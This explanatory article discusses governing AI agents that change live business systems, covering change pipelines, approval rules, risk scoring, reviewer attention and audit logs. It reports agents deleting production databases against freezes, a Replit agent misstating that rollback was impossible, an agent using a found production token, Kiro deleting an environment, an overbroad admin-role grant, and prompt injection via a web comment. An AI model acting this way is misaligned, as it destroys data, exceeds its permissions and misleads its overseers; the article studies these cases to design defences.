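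The ID works much like a plan hash, since it refers to one set of components. Salesforce also checks for staleness, as Terraform does. *Salesforce Quick Deploy*, by the deployment-tool vendor Opsera, explains that Salesforce rejects the ID if another deployment has happened since the validation. Opsera does not list manual edits on the setup screens as a cause, so a company should not assume that such edits, which could easily happen within the ten days, invalidate the ID.

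Removing a field's definition from the files does not delete the field from Salesforce. The deployment needs a separate list of components to delete. For the Legacy Tier request, this list might have only one entry, but it is the part the reviewer most needs to read.

ServiceNow's change management product deals with who has to agree to a change. ServiceNow's *Change types* divides changes into three kinds:

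| Type | Used for | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Low-risk, repeated work, such as renewing a certificate | Given in advance for a template |
| Normal | Anything that is neither standard nor an emergency, such as a scheduled database upgrade | Peer or technical approval, then the change advisory board |
| Emergency | A major incident or an urgent security patch | Straight to the board's approvers, without peer review |

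The agent should not choose the change type, because a change labeled "standard" skips the review. Auburn University, which uses ServiceNow, allows standard changes only if they do not directly alter user or business data. Under that rule, deleting Legacy Tier would be a normal change.

A change request usually describes the work in words, so approving it does not show which plan the pipeline will run. The company can link the approval to a specific plan by putting the plan's hash in the request. The apply process then checks for an approved request with the same hash before it makes any changes.

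### Legacy Tier, with a dependency found late

The administrator asked for a deletion and a permission change in one sentence. The agent should make a separate proposal for each, because they need different reviewers and one is much easier to undo.

For the permission change, the list of differences has one entry, which gives sales operations the right to edit the discount-limit field. If the agent had instead chosen the general right to customise Salesforce, the list would show that. The reviewer still has to ask whether sales operations also approves discounts, since no tool can determine that from the files. If it doesn't, the pipeline can apply the change the same day.

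The deletion takes longer, mainly because the agent may not find everything that uses the field. In *Your Three Year Salesforce Backlog Is Now This Week’s Sprint*, Lisinski describes an agent that checks what would happen if a company deleted a Region field. After four minutes, it reports one piece of code and one validation rule. It misses 14 reports that filter on the field, because companies rarely keep reports in version control. It also misses a component in an installed package that Salesforce does not let anyone export. Lisinski writes that Salesforce's own dependency query is still in beta, finds only direct dependencies and leaves out reports.

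Lisinski works for Elements.cloud, which sells a map of Salesforce dependencies. His numbers are illustrative, but the omissions are specific enough for an administrator to check. A map of Salesforce would probably not show the nightly billing export either.

The sandbox tests also miss the export, because nobody has connected the billing system to the sandbox. All tests pass, and the reviewer sees a tidy proposal to delete an old field. A careful company would therefore ask the agent to break the deletion into stages:

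1. Remove Legacy Tier from the screens and take away every account's right to read it, including service accounts. The values stay in the records.
2. Wait until all the regular jobs have run, including the ones at the end of the month.
3. Copy the values to a file outside Salesforce.
4. Delete the field.

The billing export fails on the first night, with an error that names Legacy Tier. The engineer on call checks the most recent changes, finds the first stage and proposes restoring the previous permissions. The pipeline treats this rollback as a new change and computes its plan from the current state, and a reviewer accepts it. The engineer then reruns the export, which works because the field's values were still in Salesforce. Once someone has changed the export so that it no longer reads the field, the company can start again at the first stage.

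If the company had deleted the field first, deploying the old files would have created an empty field with the same name. An administrator would have had to recover the values separately, within Salesforce's 15-day limit.

Rollback also can't undo what people did in the meantime. Revoking sales operations' access to the discount limits would not cancel a discount that customers had already received. Each proposal should therefore explain how to reverse the change and what the reversal would not restore. Irreversible steps should come last, in a separate proposal. Railway applies a similar rule in the target system by waiting 48 hours before it deletes a volume.

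A rollback should usually reverse only the faulty change, because restoring all the files to an earlier version would also remove every good change made since then.

### When someone edits the live system directly

One weekend during a sale, an administrator raises the discount limit from 20 to 30 per cent in Salesforce's settings screen. The files in version control still set the limit at 20 per cent. On Monday, while the sale is still on, the pipeline applies an unrelated change to the same settings and resets the limit to 20 per cent.

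HashiCorp's *Health* calls this mismatch "configuration drift", which occurs when a change made outside the normal process conflicts with the configuration files. An agent with a direct connection to the live system can cause drift as easily as a person can. HashiCorp points out that drift also makes later plans harder to read, because they mix the reversal of a manual edit with the change under review.

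HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can periodically check for drift, such as a setting someone changed by hand. The company using the service can then overwrite the manual edit or add it to the configuration files. An agent could prepare either change, but adding the edit to the files needs a proper review. If an attacker made the edit, an agent that routinely copied such edits into the files would make the attacker's setting part of the official configuration.

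The check can also miss the most worrying changes. HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* explains that drift detection covers only the settings that Terraform manages. The check therefore does not report a new user account that someone creates directly in the cloud platform. If an agent with a direct connection to that platform followed the stranger's web comment and created an administrator account, the drift report would look normal. To find such accounts, a company needs to compare the full list of accounts with the list it expects.

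HCP Terraform cancels a drift check when somebody starts a new run, and after a failed run it pauses further checks until a run succeeds. HashiCorp acknowledges that a workspace with frequent runs may not get checked at all, which could easily happen where agents submit changes all day.

According to HashiCorp's *Use health assessments to detect infrastructure drift*, Terraform can help find changes made outside it but cannot prevent them. As with a gateway, a company therefore has to block direct changes in the target system itself, by removing the agent's and most employees' permission to edit the live system.

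### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds software from users' descriptions, deleted the live database of an application it was helping Jason Lemkin build. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

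The warnings were the only thing protecting the live data. At the time, Replit applications used one database for both development and live use, so a destructive command in development also destroyed live records. SaaStr writes that its team had never imagined the two would share a database.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. It also told him that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, an explanation that deserves no more trust than its claim about the rollback.

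Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. According to The Stack, he said Replit had started work over the weekend on automatically separating development and production databases. Replit also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and began building a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

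Replit's current arrangement is close to a change pipeline. According to its documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the application. Replit then points out changes that could remove data, lets the user test the application on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. Replit can recover a deleted production database for seven days.

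Separate databases would have prevented the July deletion, because the agent's command would have reached only development data. But the agent can still delete a column in development, and publishing then deletes it in production if the user approves. Renaming a column is easier to get wrong, because Replit drops the column's data unless the user confirms the new name.

The separation also works only if the agent can't get credentials for the live system. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it found a token that gave access to production. People may undo the separation themselves. In a thread on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user calls the two databases "a little annoying" and asks for the old arrangement. One reply suggests connecting the live application to the development database, which would recreate the conditions for the July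 deletion.

SaaStr's remaining complaint is that the planning mode does not enforce a freeze. A change pipeline allows a freeze to be enforced by switching off the apply process. The agent can keep making proposals, but none will reach the live system until someone switches the process back on.

### Work that fits the pipeline badly

Reviewed configuration is a poor fit for data operations. If an agent has to merge 40,000 duplicate customer records, no configuration file describes the desired result, and nobody will read a list of 40,000 differences. A reviewer can instead approve the script, run it on a copy of the data, and check a sample of the results and a few totals, such as the number of records before and after.

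Neon, a database company, notes that code merges cleanly because files are text, but databases do not. Its workflow relies on snapshots that capture both the data and the structure of a database. Restoring a snapshot works well for reversing a bad merge within minutes, but by the next day it would also erase every order customers had placed since the snapshot was taken.

Some settings cannot be stored in a file, or the deployment tool does not copy them. For example, the tool Replit uses for publishing copies tables, columns and rules about who may see which rows, but it does not copy grants, which give database accounts their permissions. A reviewer could therefore approve every listed change without knowing that the grants had changed too. For settings like these, a company can have a person make the change from written instructions, or give the agent a narrow tool behind a gateway.

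Urgent repairs can't always wait for tests and review. Stanford University IT lets an emergency change start from a top-priority incident and records the change afterwards. If someone makes an unplanned change to a tracked piece of equipment or software during an emergency, ServiceNow creates an "unauthorized change request" and sends it for approval. Somebody also has to copy the repair into the configuration files, or the next deployment may undo it.

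An agent can prepare the rollback in an emergency, but it should not be able to declare an emergency, because that would let it skip much of the review.

The hardest problem may be the number of proposed changes. Jill Adams, who is responsible for AI products at the Salesforce deployment company Copado, told TFiR that coding tools can make developers 10 or 100 times as productive. She gave no data for this, but it is plausible that, as she says, the extra changes conflict with one another more often and people struggle to manage them all.

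Terraform's protection against stale plans adds to the load. When the pipeline applies one plan, every other plan based on the same state becomes invalid. If ten proposals are waiting, applying the first forces the pipeline to recompute the other nine, applying the second forces it to recompute eight, and so on, for a total of 55 plans instead of 10. A reviewer may have to look at some of them again. HashiCorp recommends keeping only one plan outstanding at a time, which avoids the repeated work but creates a queue. Splitting the configuration into parts with separate states would shorten the queue if the parts don't depend on each other.

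Adams wants to relieve the bottleneck by putting more agents into the pipeline, and Copado sells a product for this. Agents could reasonably run tests, group similar proposals and reject those with obvious errors. Letting an agent give final approval is riskier, because the text that misled the agent proposing a change could also mislead the agent approving it. Adams herself thinks a person must remain accountable for changes to the live system.

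### The agent's own setup

A new model or a reworded instruction can change what an agent proposes even if the company's software stays the same. Adams wants companies to manage agents "the same way that you would manage code". The Legacy Tier agent could have a setup file in version control, with each part under the control of a named owner:

| Part | Owner | How to fix the version | Test before a change |
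|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Team that runs the agent | Name the exact version and turn off automatic upgrades | Repeat past requests in the sandbox |
| Instructions | Salesforce administrators | Keep the text in version control | Repeat past requests, including ones the new wording should affect |
| Tool list | Security team | List each permitted tool and leave new ones off | Check that the agent can finish its usual tasks and cannot call other tools |
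| Tool descriptions | Whoever is responsible for the server | Store a hash of the text the company reviewed | Read the new text and repeat the tasks that use the tool |
| Approved servers | Security team | Record the exact address and, where possible, the software version | Connect from the sandbox without live credentials |

Changes to tool descriptions need review too, because a server can return different descriptions after the company has reviewed it. The client or gateway can hash each description when it connects, and disable the tool if the hash has changed since the review. This would catch a description that was poisoned after the review, but not a change in the code behind the tool. If a vendor runs the server, the company may have no way to detect such a code change before it takes effect.

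Keeping the agent on one model version also works only for a while, because AI developers retire old models. The company therefore needs tests to run on the replacement. For this agent, the tests should include the Legacy Tier request, the stranger's web comment and a request the agent ought to refuse.

One successful run proves little, since an agent can respond differently to the same request. Suppose a new model proposes deleting the wrong field in 2 per cent of runs. The chance that none of ten test runs shows the error is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. The company would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. That many runs may be practical if a program checks the results automatically, but not if a person has to read them.

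The agent should not be able to approve or apply changes to its own setup. It also helps to change one part at a time. If the company replaces the model and rewrites the instructions on the same day, it will have trouble working out which change caused a new error.

Some agents also save notes and reread them in later tasks. A note that sales operations needs the general right to customise Salesforce may influence the agent's next proposal as an instruction would, even though nobody has reviewed it. The company should clear such notes after each task or store them in version control and review them with the rest of the setup.

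## When a person must approve an action

A change pipeline is safe only if somebody reads the proposed changes, and when a gateway pauses a call, somebody has to approve or reject it. Reviewers who had to approve everything a company's agents do would soon stop reading the requests, so the company has to choose which actions need a person's approval.

### Sorting actions by risk

Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six government cyber security agencies wrote together, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It leaves the method to each organisation. One workable procedure has four steps:

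1. Count the people, records and programs the action affects, and check whether it changes anyone's access.
2. Estimate how likely the agent is to be wrong. The risk is higher if the agent had to guess what the user meant, can't check all the consequences, or has read text written by strangers.
3. Find out whether someone can undo the action, how long that would take and what damage would remain.
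4. Choose a control. Low-impact actions run automatically. If the impact is higher but the user clearly asked for the action and someone can undo it, the user confirms it. If the impact is high and the action is hard to undo or likely to be wrong, a second person has to approve it.

For the Legacy Tier request, the results might look like this:

| Step | Impact | Likelihood of error | Undoing it | Control |
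|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for uses of Legacy Tier | Low, because it changes nothing | High, because it can miss the billing export | Nothing to undo | Runs automatically |
| Delete Legacy Tier | High, because it affects every customer record | High, because the search may be incomplete | Possible for 15 days, with some repairs by hand | A second person approves |
| Let sales operations edit the discount-limit field | Medium, because it affects prices | Low, if the call names one field | Quick, but customers keep their discounts | The administrator confirms |

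The last row applies only if sales operations doesn't also approve discounts. If it does, someone outside the team, perhaps in finance, should approve the change.

The search runs automatically because it does no harm by itself. It is quite likely to miss something, so whoever approves the deletion needs to know what the search didn't cover.

Software can do some of this sorting with a points system. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes one in a live work-order system for businesses with several brands and stores. Each tool starts with 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical) points. A call gains a point if it affects more than ten items, has no undo path, overwrites published content, handles a batch of more than five or touches another brand. It loses a point if it affects exactly one item, and another if it stays within the user's own store. A call with a total of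 2 or more requires approval.

The result depends heavily on what the software counts. Suppose a field-deletion tool starts with a score of 2. If the software counts the customer records that lose a value, the Legacy Tier deletion gains a point and needs approval. If it counts one deleted field and treats Salesforce's 15-day recovery period as an undo path, the score falls to 1 and the deletion runs immediately. The score also excludes the likelihood of error, so a call the user specified scores the same as one the agent guessed. Pan and Hou's system can mark a tool as needing approval, and a company should ensure this mark overrides the score for tools that delete fields or grant access.

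### Why the agent must not choose

The six agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. If a prompt injection can make the agent create an administrator account, it can also make the agent classify that action as routine.

An agent can also fail to ask for approval because of an honest mistake about what an action will do. The agent at PocketOS said afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that was true, an agent told to ask before risky actions would not have asked, because the same wrong guess would have made the deletion seem safe.

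An agent may still ask for approval when the rules don't require it, which takes a few minutes of someone's time. It should not be able to waive a required approval, lower an action's risk rating or pick the approver. The approval rules, risk ratings and approver assignments should be set in the gateway or the pipeline, where the agent can't edit them.

### What a tool's hints are worth

The read-only and destructive labels on Salesforce's tools are part of MCP, where they are named `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. MCP also has `idempotentHint`, for tools that are safe to call again with the same parameters, and `openWorldHint`, for tools that interact with outside systems, such as a web search.

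Salesforce explains that a client should assume a tool without labels is potentially destructive and open to outside systems. If a company builds a tool that only looks up records and forgets to set `readOnlyHint`, a client that follows the labels will prompt the user to confirm every lookup. This is safe, but it adds to the prompts that people learn to click through.

The labels don't enforce anything. Some clients ignore them, and the protocol doesn't check them against what the tool does. The server supplies them as part of the tool's description, so a malicious server can label a tool that deletes records as read-only. An accurate label can also go out of date, for instance if someone adds a step to the Salesforce Flow behind the tool.

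The "destructive" label is also a poor guide to administrative risk. Salesforce advises companies to set `destructiveHint` on tools that delete records or change them irreversibly. A tool that creates an administrator account does neither, and the same is true of one that gives sales operations the general right to customise Salesforce. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would run both without asking. The company should therefore rate each tool's risk itself and use the labels only to make the client's prompts less annoying.

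### What an approval request should show

An approver who sees only "The agent wants to use `delete_field`. Allow?" can't make a real decision. For the Legacy Tier deletion, a useful request might read as follows, with invented numbers:

```
Change:       delete field "Legacy Tier" from customer records
System:       live Salesforce
User's words: "Remove the unused Legacy Tier field ..."
Affects:      41,300 records with a value; 62 people can see it
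Found:        no automations; 2 old reports
Not checked:  programs outside Salesforce
Asked by:     the administrator, through crm-cleanup-agent
Authority:    approved change request for this deletion
To undo:      restore within 15 days; put back on screens by hand
```

The approval request includes the user's own words so that the reviewer can compare them with the proposed action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's own staff, in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A tired reviewer might not notice a problem from the role's name alone, but it is obviously wrong next to the words "read-only".

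The approval request, like a pipeline's list of differences, should be generated from the call and the target system, not from the agent's description. Pan and Hou's tools can preview what a call would change. Their system then stores the call's exact parameters and uses them to run it after approval, which serves the same purpose as the plan hash in a pipeline. The agent can work on other tasks while it waits for approval. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason, so it can correct the proposal or explain the refusal to the user.

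"Not checked" is probably the most useful line in the example, since it might prompt the reviewer to ask who runs the billing export. It is also the easiest line for software to omit, because search results don't list what the search couldn't access.

### When one person instructs the agent and approves its work

If the administrator who typed the request also approves the action, she can catch the agent's mistakes, such as picking the wrong field. But she still believes that Legacy Tier is unused, so she will approve the deletion for the same reason she asked for it. If she is dishonest, her approval provides no protection.

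Segregation of duties therefore requires a second person to approve the deletion. This rule is easy to break by accident once agents have their own accounts, because many approval systems check only that the requester and the approver are different accounts. If `crm-cleanup-agent` submits the request and the administrator who instructed it approves, the system accepts the approval even though only one person was involved. The system must instead compare the approver with the person who instructed the agent, who can be identified from a token that names both the user and the agent.

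The second person must also decide personally. If the reviewer has an agent that answers routine requests, the deletion request could pass from one agent to another without a person reading it. Approvals should go through a channel that no agent can use, such as a prompt on the reviewer's phone. The six agencies suggest that several agents could approve moderate-risk actions by consensus, and that high-risk actions could require both consensus and a person's approval. But text that misleads one agent could mislead them all, as with agents that review proposals in a pipeline, so their consensus is a weaker safeguard than the same number of independent votes.

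If a small company has only one Salesforce administrator, she can ask someone from the team that uses the data to approve deleting a field. That person can tell whether anyone still reads the field without knowing how to delete it. If nobody is available, a waiting period before the deletion takes effect would at least give others time to object.

### How much reviewing a company can afford

The time that approvals take each day is

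*R* = *N* × *h* × *m*

where *N* is the number of administrative actions per day, *h* is the share that the rules hold for approval and *m* is the number of minutes per review. Suppose a company's agents carry out 300 actions a day, its rules hold 10 per cent of them, and a review takes eight minutes. The total is 300 × 0.10 × 8 = 240 minutes, or four hours. If the company held every action, it would need 40 hours of reviewing a day, which is full-time work for five people. If the number of actions grew sixfold, as Salesforce's weekly MCP calls did in one quarter, even the 10 per cent would take 24 hours.

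Over four weeks, Pan and Hou's system handled 1,247 calls that changed something, or about 62 per working day. The rules raised the risk rating of 18.3 per cent of these calls on average. If each of those were held for an eight-minute review, the reviews would take about an hour and a half a day. The true load was probably lower, because not every call with a raised rating needed approval.

Pan and Hou also report that the rules unnecessarily raised the rating of 23 of the 1,247 calls, or 1.84 per cent. In one case, the system flagged a head-office manager's inventory query because nobody had finished setting up her new role. But if the rules raised about 228 ratings, roughly a tenth of those increases were unnecessary, which is closer to what a reviewer would experience. The paper gives no figure for risky calls that the rules failed to flag.

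The formula treats *m* as fixed, but reviewers can shorten it. If 30 requests need four hours of review and the reviewer has one hour, the reviewer must either spend two minutes on each or let the queue grow. Agents also work at night, when reviewers are mostly off duty, so some requests will wait until morning however short the reviews are.

### How carefully people approve

The best measurements of approval habits come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which by default used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its August 2026 figure is 97 per cent.

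A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 99 in 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of them. Measuring attention requires knowing which commands were dangerous. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

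The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a product to promote, and the study supported its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. Even so, with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, a confirmation button can hardly count as a strong control on its own.

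People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another design rather than a concern about danger, but they show that people read the plans. For the Legacy Tier request, this favours asking for approval once, with every proposed change listed, over prompting separately for each tool call.

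Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have at some point used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. An employee who gets too many prompts in a business system may look for a similar setting, or connect the agent by a route that doesn't require approval.

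### Fewer prompts through tighter limits

A company can cut the number of prompts without giving the agent more freedom. Claude Code has a sandbox, which here means limits on the files and network addresses that commands can reach, not a test copy of a system. The agent works without asking within those limits, and the user gets a prompt only when it tries to go outside them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal tests. In the reviewing example, the same reduction would leave about five requests a day instead of 30.

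That figure comes from coding and may not carry over to enterprise administration, but the method does. An agent connected only to Salesforce's read-only record server needs no approval for its lookups, because they can't change records. Anthropic later called this approach containment, which means limiting what an agent can do rather than supervising what it does. Containment helps less with the Legacy Tier deletion, because the agent needs to be able to delete the field to do its job.

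### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, uses a second language model to decide most approvals. In the version Anthropic described in March, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without a check. The second model, a classifier, judges all other actions in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning.

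The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue it into a bad decision, and a malicious web page can't address it directly. Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
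| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes most unnecessary interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the code's history. An instruction such as "Let sales operations edit discount limits" could cause the same error, because it sounds like consent to grant any permission that would allow this.

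In the August study, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

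Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports worse results from outside testing, in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions in a set of deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks.

The classifier is probably better than a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts, but not necessarily better than a colleague who reads one deletion request with the affected records listed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and that it would email enterprise administrators before changing their default. A company that relies on Claude's approval prompts to protect Salesforce should check this setting or, better, require approval in a gateway, where a change to the app can't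 remove the requirement.

### How far the coding evidence applies

Developers may see hundreds of approval prompts a day, many of them for long shell commands that are hard to read. An administrator who approves three field deletions a month may well be more careful. It is also easier to identify which of an administrator's actions need approval. A call to `delete_field` is always a deletion, unlike a shell command, which can do almost anything, so a simple rule can hold every such call for approval without a classifier.

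Dangerous changes in business software can be harder to recognise than the command the testers missed, which was clearly dangerous. Giving a team the right to customise Salesforce looks like ordinary administration, and the reviewer has to know how the company divides its work to see the problem. Developers can also often recover from an error through version control, while a company can't recall customer data that outsiders have copied.

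Neither Salesforce nor ServiceNow appears to have published comparable figures for people who approve agents' changes. A company can measure its own reviewers by copying the testers' study. The security team occasionally adds a harmful request to the approval queue, with its apply step disabled, and records whether the reviewer rejects it. If reviewers approve most of these test requests, requiring approval for more actions will not make the company safer.

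### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an Amazon coding agent called Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment. The report also said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that such changes would normally require.

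Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS.

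The two accounts of the December outage are compatible on the main points. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and an agent with the engineer's permissions would have had the same broad access. A person could have used the same role to delete the same environment, but would have been less likely to choose deletion as a repair. An approval step should catch this kind of choice by an agent.

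Amazon also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. Either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro to act without asking, but neither account establishes which. If the engineer approved it, the same person instructed the agent and approved its work.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. It did not specify in its post whether a colleague reviews each change or only the decision to give an engineer access. If colleagues review only the access decision, an engineer with approved access could still let Kiro delete an environment.

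A second dispute followed in March, after several outages on Amazon's retail website. Roytburg (2026) reports four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss it. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a reported new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

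Amazon called the report of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon confirms the peer review after the December outage but disputes the press reports of a rule about senior engineers.

A rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes might not have caught the wiki incident. An engineer made the change, so a gateway that holds agents' calls for approval would not have intercepted it, and the engineer might not have thought to declare the AI's advice. A rule based on the change itself, such as requiring a second approver for every deletion in a live system, applies whether the idea came from an agent, an engineer or an old wiki page.

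## Recording what the agent did

Neither account of the Kiro outage establishes whether the engineer approved the deletion or had let the agent act without asking. An audit record is a stored account of who did what, to what, when and on whose authority, and it should settle that kind of question in minutes.

### A record of the permission change

For the Legacy Tier request, the record of the permission change might look like this, with invented details:

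```
Time:         12 November 2026, 14:32:08 UTC
User:         the administrator
Agent:        crm-cleanup-agent, setup version 14
Authority:    token naming both; user consented on 2 November
Tool:         set_field_access
Parameters:   team "Sales Operations", field "Discount Limit",
              access "edit"
Policy:       version 7; decision: allow once the user confirms
Approved by:  the administrator, 14:31:50
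Before:       Sales Operations can read the field
After:        Sales Operations can read and edit the field
Result:       succeeded
Trace ID:     7c1e09d4...
```

The record needs the parameters because the administrator's sentence could describe either this change or the general right to customise Salesforce. It needs the earlier state so that someone can reverse the change correctly. The agent's version identifies its setup file, which specifies the model, instructions and tools. If version 14 chooses permissions that are too broad, the company can search for every other change it made.

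The policy version matters because a call that the gateway properly allowed in November might break a rule the company adds in January. VeriWeave Govern stores a hash of the policy set with each decision, so an investigator can run an old request against the old rules. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues designed the system to return the same decision and reasons each time, provided the evidence and other inputs are also the same. A different result would suggest a fault in the gateway or an altered record.

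A company that saves only the web status code of each tool call could record a failed permission change as a successful one. *Observability*, part of the documentation for the AISIX gateway, warns that a failed tool call usually still has the status code 200, which normally means success. AISIX puts the failure in separate error fields.

The gateway should record refused calls too. If it blocked a call to `create_user` during the Legacy Tier job, the refusal might be the first sign that the agent had followed the instructions in the stranger's web comment.

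### The same change through a shared account

Suppose the agent had used a service account that it shares with the billing export, and the company had only Salesforce's logs. They would contain the service account's name instead of the administrator's and the agent's. The company could still find out what had changed and reverse it, but it couldn't answer these questions:

- Who asked for the change, and was that person entitled to make it?
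- Did the agent make it, or another program with the same credential?
- Did the person who approved it also request it?
- Which other changes did the same agent make?
- Whose access should the company suspend while it investigates?

An investigator could compare the time of the change with the agent's own log. This might show what probably made the change, but the investigator couldn't be certain if several programs were using the account at that moment.

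A record with the right names can also mislead. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker takes over a purchasing agent's excessive permissions and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions, so the attack takes longer to detect.

### What the host, gateway and target system can record

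No single system has all the information for the example record. The agent's host, the gateway and Salesforce each have part of it:

| Information | Agent's host | Gateway | Target system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Text the agent read before acting | Yes | Only text that passed through it | Only text it supplied |
| Tool and parameters | Yes | Yes | Only the resulting API request |
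| Policy decision | Only the reply to the call | Yes | No |
| State before and after | Only if the agent looked it up | Only if the gateway looked it up | Yes |
| Changes made by other routes | No | No | Yes |

Wang (2026) makes a similar division in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. A gateway is a good place to record the traffic that passes through it, but the agent's own software must record the agent's planning and use of local tools. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway and also publishes software for running agents.

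The host's log is often the least dependable of the three. It may be on a laptop where the user or the agent can delete it, and sometimes nobody has switched it on. For example, according to Cline's *OpenTelemetry Events Reference*, the coding agent emits its events only when the user or company has enabled the feature.

The PocketOS deletion shows why the target system's log is essential, since a gateway would not have recorded the agent's direct call. Railway could record the deletion and the token, but not that the agent was supposed to be working in staging.

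### Joining the records

An investigator needs a shared identifier to bring the three logs together. The web standards body W3C has defined one in a format called Trace Context, which works roughly like this:

1. When the administrator sends her request, the host creates a random trace ID for the whole job and a shorter ID for each step.
2. The host puts both IDs in a field called `traceparent` and attaches it to the tool call.
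3. The gateway logs its decision under the same trace ID. It then replaces the step ID with one of its own and forwards the call.
4. The MCP server does the same and passes the field to the target system, if that system accepts it.
5. A search for the trace ID returns all the entries, arranged by which step started which.

Some MCP software already did this, but the July 2026 revision made the field names part of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A program that renamed `traceparent` would break the trace, according to Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change.

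The revision also removed MCP's session ID, so a company that used it to group an agent's calls now needs another identifier. Each request now carries the client's name and version. This is convenient for logging, but the client supplies both, so a modified client could give a false name.

A faulty or malicious client can reuse an old trace ID or invent one, so the gateway should take the names of the user and agent from the verified token and use the trace ID only to find related entries. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to diagnose slow requests, but an audit needs a record of every permission change.

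Most of the field names are still unsettled. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, is developing field names for agents. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's ID, name and version, the model, and the conversation's ID, but labels the conventions "Development". The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found no official release there as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's reference page *MCP* now marks all of the protocol's fields as moved.

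A company can already use these names if it records which version of them it uses. It would still need to add its own fields for the approver, the policy version, and the state before and after a change.

### Salesforce's log of MCP calls

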